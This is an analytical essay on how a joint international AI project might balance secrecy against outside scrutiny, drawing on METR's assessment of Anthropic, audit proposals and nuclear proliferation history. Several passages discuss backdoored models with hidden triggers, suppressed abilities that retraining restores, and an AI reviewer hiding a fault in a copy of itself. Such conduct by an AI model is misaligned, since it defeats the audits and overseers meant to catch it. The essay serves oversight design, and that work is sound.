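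Outsiders cannot settle the question from the scores alone. OpenAI measured every model on text from its own private code, which it had kept out of training. Keeping the text private stops rivals from training on it but also prevents anyone else from repeating the measurement. A joint project could let a regulator run the test on the private text, and could publish the rough amount of computation behind each model so that readers could tell gains due to better methods from those due to bigger training runs.

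Publishing how much computation a model took to train would carry its own risk. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reported a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train. A covert project with 10,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could carry out 10^26 operations in about 290 days. McCandlish revealed no training method, but a government that had assumed it needed ten times as many chips might now think a secret attempt worthwhile. A regulator would learn from the same number that a legal limit of 10^26 operations is too high to stop the training of such models.

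The losses themselves were of almost no use to a criminal, but they gave rival developers a sign of where to invest, since they suggested that pretraining still produced gains. In the blog post *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, AI researcher Raschka (2026) welcomed them as rare evidence of this from a closed laboratory.

They also prompted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, to release the company's own loss curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心, the curve included three unreleased models, and the one from November had a much higher capability score than Anthropic's best public model.

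In the terms of the race model, the two companies had told each other something about Δ, the gap between them. The information was limited because laboratories split text into pieces differently and test on different data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Each company could see that the other was speeding up but could not tell exactly who was ahead. A capability score measured the same way at both companies would show the gap much more clearly. That would make a common limit easier to enforce, but if the gap turned out to be small, it might also make the race more dangerous until the limit took effect.

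### Routine releases and separate decisions

A joint project could routinely release verdicts and procedures, after removing any dangerous detail from the procedures. It could also routinely release overall scores for models that the public can already use, because anyone with access could roughly measure those scores.

The project should decide case by case whether to publish scores for unreleased models, because outsiders have no other way to learn them and a series of them shows how fast the project is moving. It should be most careful when a competitor is close behind. It should also decide case by case on figures for computation and on detailed scores that show which steps of a dangerous task a model can do. It should keep elicitation methods and transcripts internal unless someone has checked the particular item. Test questions should stay secret while the test is in use, and dangerous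 ones should stay secret for longer.

Some critics would cite Herbert York's point about the Soviet bomb and object that even a verdict reveals too much, because it tells others what is possible. This objection is weak for abilities that every developer already tests for, such as helping with viruses or hacking, but much stronger for surprising ones, such as finding a way to train AI with a tenth of the usual computation.

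The project could handle surprising results by wording its verdicts broadly. From "This model needs the strictest safeguards", readers could not tell whether the danger lies in biology, hacking or AI research. A regulator with access to the other layers could find out.

The project would also have to avoid revealing results through its silence. If it normally published a verdict within a month of testing a model and then missed a deadline, outsiders would guess that it had found something dangerous. A fixed delay of six months for every unreleased model would prevent this and give the project time to warn defenders. But six months would be too long if a model was about to be released to the public, so the project would have to publish that model's verdict before release.

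## Whether secrecy weakens outside scrutiny of safety claims

If only a regulator sees the full test results, everyone else has to take the regulator's word for what they mean. Some critics of secret projects think that isn't good enough. Their argument has three premises:

1. A safety claim deserves trust only if people without a stake in it can try to refute it.
2. They cannot try to refute it without the evidence.
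3. Secrecy keeps the evidence from them.

If all three premises are true, nobody should trust a secret project's claim that its AI is safe. But the argument works only if "people" means the same thing throughout. If it means the public, secrecy does hide the evidence from them, but the first premise is doubtful. Bank depositors never see confidential loan records, yet they are safer because supervisors check those records. If "people" includes a few outsiders with clearance, the first premise is plausible but the third is false, because a project can show those outsiders what it hides from everyone else. The conclusion therefore follows only if trust requires scrutiny by the public.

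Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a reason to think that secrecy often weakens outside scrutiny. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so a reviewer's verdict depends heavily on judgment. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust the evaluators' answers to hard scientific questions. Published evidence would let the scientists form their own views and notice which evaluators were incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

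Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible, partly because companies need to protect intellectual property. But if a project hides too much from the public, review by a few cleared people stops being a good substitute for public scrutiny. How much it can hide depends first on what those reviewers see.

### Five levels of access

| Form of scrutiny | What the reviewer gets | A fault it could reveal | A fault it could miss |
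|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The project's own account | A conclusion that the reported scores do not support | A bad score that the project left out |
| Use of the model | Answers to the reviewer's own questions | A dangerous answer to an ordinary question | A dangerous answer that only a rare phrase triggers |
| Access to internals | The model's weights and internal activity | A dangerous ability that a little retraining brings back | Training on the answers to the safety test |
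| Staff and records | Training data, logs, drafts and interviews | A private report that is less confident than the public one | An experiment that worked only by luck |
| Full replication | Everything needed to train the model again | A result that nobody can repeat | A danger that neither team thought to test for |

The table lists forms of access from least to most revealing, but a project can grant one without granting those above it. For example, a reviewer might read all the training records without ever querying the model.

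*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that reviewers who can only question a model will miss serious faults. For example, a model might have a hidden trigger, behaving well unless the user's message contains a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so a reviewer who tried a million every second would need about four years to test them all. A reviewer with the weights can calculate how changing each word would alter the model's answer, and use this to search for words that make a harmful answer more likely. This search may still miss the trigger, but it is far more effective than guessing.

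A reviewer with access to the weights can also retrain the model briefly. If a few hours of training restore a dangerous ability, the project had only suppressed it, not removed it, and someone who stole the weights could restore it too. Casper and colleagues thought reviewers should also see documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, which help them decide what to examine. They suggested ways to limit leaks, such as a remote interface that runs the reviewer's calculations without handing over the weights, or a secure room on the developer's premises.

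More recent work on auditing focuses more on the organisation that builds the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. A joint project would probably need a level near the top, because its members would include governments that suspect one another of cheating.

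Full replication is the most convincing check but would rarely be practical. Training a frontier model again costs about as much as it did the first time, and the second team would have to learn every method the project wanted to protect. Letting reviewers repeat the most important experiments on a small model would be cheaper, but some faults appear only in large ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

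The fullest recent test of cleared review took place at Anthropic. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information might help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic said it would instead give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

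METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because people have less time to find a model's faults if it quickly helps to build its successor. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

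Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about other choices in the analysis. With different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned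 to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. If the rate of progress had risen from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger speedup in their own work, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

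Readers could not check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. That is believable, since a rival that knew Anthropic's bottlenecks would know better where to spend its own money. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

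Many people probably saw only the headline estimate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described development as happening "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but did not mention that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. Using the private data, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 based on one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was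 technically defensible, but it understated the acceleration.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

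### What cleared review achieved and missed

Secrecy does not make outside scrutiny impossible. METR could find the difference between the two versions of the August report only because it had read both, and it was free to publish what it found. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report cited a staff survey with problems in its sample size and question framing.

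METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. A joint project should copy this rule, because readers who know where the gaps are can discount the conclusions that depend on them. The project should also ask reviewers whether each redaction is justified. For the pilot report discussed in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public would miss. But for the February 2026 report, METR stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

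The case offers less support for replacing public scrutiny altogether. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Such ambiguous evidence benefits from many critics, but a small team interpreted it, and not all of them agreed. METR itself thought the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

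One remedy would be to give a second cleared team the same secret evidence and keep the two teams apart until both had finished. If one team estimated 1.3 and the other 3, the public would learn how much the estimate depended on who interpreted the data, without seeing any of Anthropic's methods. The project could also give every redaction an expiry date, so that outside scientists could eventually check whether the reviewers had been right.

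The review also came late. METR published its doubts about the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date those doubts concerned. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic's models improved as much in that time as they previously did in seven and a half months. A security-cleared reviewer working permanently inside a project could give a warning sooner, but only if the rules let the reviewer publish before the full report is ready.

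METR could not insist on seeing anything. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies. It has separately conceded that its 2025 practices would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

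Every outside reviewer is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. If a joint project protected its secrets at SL5 and sent copies to a reviewer protected at SL2, thieves would target the reviewer. Reviewers of the most sensitive material should therefore work on the project's premises and leave their notes there.

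### Oversight from inside

METR could publish a criticism of Anthropic but had no power to stop a training run. A joint project could give that power to an internal body. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such a body for a project run by the US government. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or reject important decisions, especially decisions to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. An internal audit team would examine how the project managed risk. Another team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. It would be separate from the people managing the risks so that nobody assessed their own work.

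The board would depend on what the technical staff told it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wanted the staff to report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance. The reporting threshold should be well below the level at which the project must pause, so that the board has time to act. For emergencies, the design borrows from CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

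Staff who disagreed with their managers would have a dissent channel, which would have to resolve each complaint, not just record it. A representative could speak for the employee to keep their name secret. Whistleblower law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up made a catastrophe less likely.

Brundage also relies on employees as a check. He wants the world to be confident that if leaders made a false claim about the project's systems, employees who knew better would quickly disprove it. But he considers dividing the project's secrets among separate groups, and an employee who knows only one part of a training method may be unable to tell whether a claim about the whole model is false. The threat of prison for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, as in the MAGIC proposal, would discourage even those who could tell from speaking up. A treaty could reduce both problems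 by making it lawful for any employee to tell the cleared reviewers anything, and by letting reviewers combine what employees from different groups tell them.

Reviewers would then need freedom to use what they heard. OpenAI's recent agreement with Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, limits that freedom. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives the company some control over its employees' criticism. In a joint project, the board, rather than the managers whom employees might be criticising, could confirm the information.

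Internal bodies have better access than outsiders and can act faster, but their members have a stake in the project. A board member who helped to approve a model has a reason not to find fault with it later. The board is mainly useful for preventing mistakes. Outsiders still need some way to know it is doing its job, such as published counts of the requests it has refused and the complaints it has upheld.

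### Government evaluators and rival states

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, he compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that bank supervisors work for the state and a bank cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The essay is a polemic, and some of its accusations go well beyond its evidence, but this point seems right.

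Government evaluators with a legal right to stay would solve the problem at a private company, but they would be less independent at a joint project, because the governments that sent them would also own it. A finance minister who has put billions into the project may not welcome a report that its best model is too dangerous to use. Security agencies may also prefer to keep their findings secret, as the NSA apparently does when it examines companies' unreleased models.

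Reviewers from a rival state would have the opposite bias. They would gain from embarrassing the project, so they would look hard for faults. This would make their approval more convincing but their objections less so.

An invented example illustrates how much the choice of reviewer could matter. Before the review, the public thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A friendly reviewer approves 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, while a rival approves 50% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones. Given these rates, the friendly reviewer's approval should raise the public's estimate that the model is safe from 50% to about 61%, while the rival's approval should raise it to about 91%.

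| What the reviewer does | Chance the model is safe, friendly reviewer | Chance the model is safe, rival reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 61% | 91% |
| Objects | 11% | 34% |

A review is most informative when a rival approves or a friend objects. A panel that included both rivals and friends would be more useful than one with only rivals or only friends, provided each member could publish a separate opinion. If the panel had to agree on a single text, a rival could block every report, or the majority could leave out the rival's doubts.

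Reviewers from rival countries would also have the most to gain from stealing what they saw. The project could show them test results and risk assessments but share training methods only with reviewers from member states. The rival reviewers could then complain, as the Soviet scientist did in 1946, that the evidence was too incomplete to judge. That complaint would be harder to dismiss if cleared reviewers from neutral countries agreed that the missing part mattered.

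### Who picks the reviewers

AI companies currently choose their own outside reviewers. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz considers them good choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A reviewer that might accept such an offer in the future has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

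METR has weaker financial ties. It takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of the company's models for its research. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR criticised the August report despite these ties, but they could still have influenced judgments that the public cannot check. METR would be easier to defend against an accusation of bias if somebody other than Anthropic had chosen it.

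Strict conflict-of-interest rules would also exclude many qualified reviewers, because people who understand frontier AI well enough to review it have often worked at one of the companies or know people who do. According to Gyges, METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees. That is too few to cover every developer, even if nobody had a conflict of interest.

A joint project could have several countries' scientific academies nominate a pool of reviewers and then draw three names at random. Suppose 5 of the 20 people in the pool are too lenient. If the project picked the reviewers itself, it could choose three lenient ones. With a random draw, the chance that all three are lenient is below 1%, and the chance of a lenient majority is about 14%. The project might reasonably want the right to exclude a few people as security risks. If it used that right to exclude 5 strict reviewers,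 the chance of a lenient majority would rise to about 24%, so a separate body should approve each exclusion.

Reviewers may also avoid disputing redactions if the project's director can cut their budget. Member states could pay into a separate fund several years in advance and appoint reviewers for fixed terms, so that no reviewer would lose a job for publishing an unwelcome report.

### Whether AI could do the reviewing

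AI reviewers might seem to solve several of these problems. An AI system could read every document inside the project's data centre, including records of thousands of experiments that human reviewers would never reach, and send out only a short verdict. The project could then delete the system so that it carried nothing else away.

An AI reviewer's judgment may not be good enough. A project could test this by showing the AI pairs of safety research proposals and counting how often it agreed with a panel of experts about which was better. Suppose the AI agreed with the panel on 55 of 100 pairs, while other human experts agreed on 80. Guessing would give about 50, and with only 100 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the AI might be no better than guessing.

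A newer model would not necessarily do better. METR's estimated speedup at Anthropic was for well-specified tasks, and Brinsa points out that it is uncertain how much such gains help with open-ended work. Judging a research proposal is open-ended because no program can check the answer.

Taking a majority vote among several reviewers would improve accuracy more with human reviewers than with AI reviewers. If three people each had an 80% chance of choosing the better proposal and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Three AI reviewers with a 55% chance each would reach only 57%. Copies of the same model would do worse because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

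Such a test would not settle the matter, because choosing a promising proposal is different from checking a finished safety claim. The panel's answers would also be opinions, and in this example other experts disagree with a fifth of them. AI reviewers could still do narrower jobs whose results people can check, such as rerunning a statistical analysis or searching a million transcripts for signs of cheating. Human reviewers could then read the fifty most suspicious transcripts.

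The independence of AI reviewers would also be a problem. If only one project were authorized, the most capable AI reviewer would probably be that project's own model. If that model had learned to hide a fault, nobody should rely on it to report the same fault in a copy of itself.

### Proving a property without revealing the secret

Brundage notes that arms control faces a similar challenge, since sceptical outsiders need to verify a system's properties without making it less secure. Arms-control researchers have found a way to do this for nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, and the country that owns it does not want to reveal the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that works roughly like this:

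1. The inspector chooses a warhead at random from a deployed missile to use as a reference. A country is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles.
2. The host country secretly prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors, each already loaded with a count. The count at each point is chosen so that, with the neutrons that pass through a real warhead, it adds up to the same total everywhere, say 1,000. Where 300 neutrons would get through, the host loads 700.
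3. The inspector decides which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the object under test.
4. The host shines a neutron beam through both. If both are real, every detector shows about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

A fake that let 450 neutrons through at that point would produce a reading of 1,150. The host could hide this by loading 550 into one set of detectors. But if the inspector put that set behind the real warhead, it would show 850. The host has a 50% chance of being caught each time, so the chance of going undetected five times in a row is 1 in 32, about 3%. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the idea with arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads.

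A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. A joint project could first publish a fingerprint of its model, a short number that is calculated from the weights and would change if anyone altered them. It could then prove that the model with this fingerprint scored, for example, 40% on a certain test, without showing outsiders the weights.

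Computing such proofs is slow. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang described a system that could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per run, a test of 200 questions with ten attempts at each would take 500 hours, or about three weeks. Frontier models are much larger and would take longer, though better methods and more chips would reduce the time.

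Even a free and instant proof would leave important questions open. The warhead method compares an object with a reference that everyone accepts as real, but nobody has a reference model that everyone accepts as safe. A proof can establish a model's score on a test, but not whether the test measures the danger or whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. It also could not have answered METR's question about Anthropic, which depended on interviews and on weighing conflicting evidence.

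The fingerprint also identifies only the model that took the test, so a project could test a safe model and secretly run a dangerous one. To detect this, inspectors would need a complete list of the project's large data centres and a reliable record of which model each one was running. Chips that could produce such a record without revealing the weights would let cleared reviewers confirm that the model they had examined was the one in use.

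## Member states' access as a route for proliferation

Member governments would have access to a joint project's secrets for as long as the project lasted, while cleared reviewers would see them for a few months at a time. Many of the scientists producing the secrets would also be citizens of member states. A member could use what it learned to build its own AI, or a foreign spy could reach the project through its least careful member. The size of both risks depends on what membership includes.

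### What a member can receive

A treaty could grant each of the following without the others.

| What the member receives | What it could do without the project | Whether the project could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the models | Keep the answers, and perhaps train a smaller model to imitate them | Yes, by cutting off access |
| Profits | Buy chips or hire AI researchers | No, but it could stop future payments |
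| Research findings | Train better models on its own chips | No |
| Weights | Run the model and remove its safeguards | No, unless the hardware can lock or erase them |
| Staff who return home | Repeat the project's methods, including parts nobody wrote down | No |

Profits seem harmless, but a country that already has the research findings could spend its profits on the chips it needs to use them.

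Returning staff are easy to overlook because they take no files. A scientist who spends five years at the project learns which experiments failed, and published papers rarely report that. A former employee who can rule out eight of the ten approaches a national laboratory would otherwise have to try saves it most of the work.

### How the risk grows with membership

Suppose each member has a 3% chance each year of leaking the project's main training method, whether through theft, carelessness or a decision by its government. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 26% for ten members (1 − 0.97^10) and 60% for thirty. Over five years, the chance for ten members rises to 78%.

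Nobody has measured the 3%, and real leaks would not be independent. Members might all run the same software, so a single flaw could expose every one of them. If the ten members always leaked together, the yearly chance of a leak would be 3%, not 26%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of a leak when members share weaknesses. But one leak can also lead to others, because a government that finds out another member is secretly using the method at home may start doing the same. That does not change the chance of the first leak, but more countries end up with their own programmes than the calculation would suggest.

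Assuming equal access is just as unrealistic. Suppose the first ten members see the research and the next twenty can only use the models, which gives each of the twenty a 0.2% chance of leaking the method. The total risk for thirty members falls from 60% to 29%. If the next twenty instead see everything and have weaker security, with a 6% chance each of leaking the method, the total risk rises to 79%. The 60% figure could therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on what later members are allowed to see.

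A count of countries also leaves out the differences between them. A member that sends 200 scientists and hires a dozen contractors has more ways to lose a secret than one that sends two scientists.

### Klaus Fuchs and borrowed clearances

The physicist Klaus Fuchs spied on the American bomb project as a member of the British team. He had been a Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933, and he volunteered to help the Soviet Union in 1942, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. By then he was already working on Britain's own bomb project, for which he had received clearance in 1941 (History of Government, *What's the Context?*, 2020). He moved to the American project in 1943.

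American agencies all relied on Britain's decision to clear him and did not check him themselves. According to an FBI file, British officials had assured General Groves that British security had cleared every member of their team. The army never asked the FBI to investigate any of them, and the FBI had agreed in 1943 to leave the project's staff alone unless military intelligence asked for help.

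Fuchs later said he had at first meant only to tell the Soviet Union that work on a bomb was under way, but his contacts wanted more. In his confession, reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said the worst thing he had done was to pass on the principle of the plutonium bomb's design while he was at Los Alamos. By a common estimate, his information saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Acheson's committee had estimated in 1946 that the first disclosure under its plan might save a rival up to a year.

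The wartime partnership had shrunk by 1947, but Fuchs could still use it. The United States, Britain and Canada had begun meeting to agree on which of their shared wartime secrets to release, so that none would publish something the others wanted to protect. Fuchs attended the conference that November. A British official requested clearance for him on 22 October, and the US Atomic Energy Commission granted it on 7 November, apparently without asking the FBI to check his name. By 1949 the FBI could connect Fuchs with a captured German list of Communists and Soviet agents, and with the notebook of an acquitted suspect in the Canadian spy case. A check in 1947 might have found some of this.

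As a sensible safeguard, delegates to the conference could discuss only secrets that all three countries already knew. But a spy in the room could still learn which secrets the allies thought most worth keeping. A joint AI project would need similar meetings to decide what to publish, and it would need to vet the attendees especially carefully.

Fuchs kept passing information until early 1949. After he confessed in January 1950, the FBI wanted to question him quickly to find his American contacts. British officials first said that the law did not allow this before his trial, then that a new interrogator might disturb the trust their own interrogator had built. The FBI did not interview him until 20 May, and complained that the delays had seriously hampered its search. During the interviews Fuchs identified photographs of Harry Gold, the American who had carried his information.

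The Atomic Energy Commission told the FBI that its policy had been "to accept British and Canadian investigations and clearances" for their own citizens, just as those countries accepted American ones. The FBI proposed instead that the foreign government send a written report on each person and that the person fill in a questionnaire for the FBI to check. A joint AI project could adopt both ideas. Its members could also agree in advance who may question a suspected spy, although governments will be reluctant to let foreign agencies investigate their citizens.

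### A. Q. Khan and the URENCO consortium

Fuchs belonged to a member state's official team, but the most damaging leak from URENCO, a European uranium consortium, came through a contractor's employee from a non-member country.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up URENCO in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas so fast that its heavier and lighter forms begin to separate. A few rounds of this produce reactor fuel, and many more produce material for a bomb. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for URENCO's Dutch partner. He had only limited clearance, but in 1974 he helped translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge and spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo.

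Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so the leak reached at least four countries.

The West German documents leaked through a Dutch subcontractor. Even perfect security at West Germany's own laboratories would not have protected the design, because the consortium had sent it to the Netherlands, where German security officers had no authority. A joint AI project would face the same problem if it sent training code to companies in several member states.

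Khan's list of European companies that could make centrifuge parts was valuable too, because a design is of little use to a country that cannot make the parts itself. Someone leaving an AI project might similarly know which firms sell suitable chips and cooling equipment without asking buyers many questions.

A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Even if the conviction had stood, he would probably not have served a sentence while Pakistan's government was protecting him. MAGIC's threat to imprison scientists who break their non-disclosure agreements has the same weakness, because it depends on the scientist's own government to enforce it, and that government may want the secret.

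### Whether civilian nuclear aid led to weapons

Two cases of spying are too few to show how often shared technology leads to new weapons programmes. Political scientists have looked for a pattern across many countries by studying the large trade in civilian nuclear technology that developed after 1950.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements, signed from 1950 to 2000, to share nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. The paper concluded that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

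The aid may not have caused the weapons programmes, because suppliers choose whom to help. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found that strategic interests explained their choices much better than concern about proliferation did. A supplier might help a friendly country because it has a dangerous neighbour, and the country might want a bomb for the same reason. Fuhrmann's study took security threats into account, but a statistical measure of threat may miss some of what a government fears.

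The kind of aid may also matter. *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal. Kroenig had separately linked proliferation to a narrower category of aid, namely enrichment technology, reprocessing technology (which extracts plutonium from used fuel) and bomb designs. If those account for most of the danger, suppliers could withhold them and share the rest fairly safely.

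In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) asked whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. For every country in every year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began a weapons programme the following year.

| Country's situation | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
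|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

Under the wider definition, countries with nuclear power seemed more than twice as likely to seek weapons before Miller allowed for wealth and industry, which make it easier to build both reactors and bombs. Afterwards, their odds were only 40% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Seven of nine versions of the analysis suggested that nuclear power reduces the risk, but none of the nine results was statistically significant.

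The evidence is thin because weapons programmes are rare. The 0.51% figure comes from only four programmes in 780 country-years. One was Iran's, which began when work on the country's power reactor had stopped, and leaving Iran out noticeably weakened the apparent link. Miller's result is therefore better evidence against a very strong effect than against a modest one.

Some simpler counts support Miller. Twenty-eight countries had built or started building reactors by 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Only five of the countries that did pursue one had started building reactors first. Among countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with nuclear power succeeded, compared with three of the eight without it.

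The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which covered research and training, while Miller counted power stations and left out research reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a station. The know-how from those agreements could have increased the risk of proliferation in those countries, even if power stations elsewhere added little to it.

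Miller thinks nuclear power stations make weapons technically easier to build but politically harder. A country with reactors has inspectors and foreign contractors on its sites, so other governments are more likely to notice a secret weapons programme. It also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller was writing, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Many programmes relied on imported fuel, and sanctions could disrupt the supply if a country tried to build a bomb.

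In an AI project, API access to the models most resembles this dependence on fuel. If a member started a covert AI program, the project could cut off its access, and the member's hospitals and companies would suffer immediately. Research findings resemble the training and know-how in Fuhrmann's agreements, since the project cannot withdraw them later. Model weights are worse than reactors in this respect, because a stolen model needs no further supplies from the project.

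### Intelsat's free access to technical data

The satellite consortium Intelsat was much more generous to its members than these cases suggest is wise. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members under the 1964 agreements received satellite service, a return on their investment, and the right to run their own ground stations in exchange for their money. They could also win contracts in proportion to their investment if their prices and quality were competitive, and they had free access to all of the consortium's inventions, technical data and information.

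The Europeans particularly wanted that information. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get. They mainly gained access to the technology and a say in running the system.

Some Intelsat members later built satellite systems that competed with it, which they could not have done in 1964. National systems were competing with Intelsat in the 1970s, and regional ones, including Europe's EUTELSAT, in the 1980s. Intelsat's information rule may have helped members build these systems, although satellite technology was spreading anyway and the 1973 agreements allowed separate regional systems.

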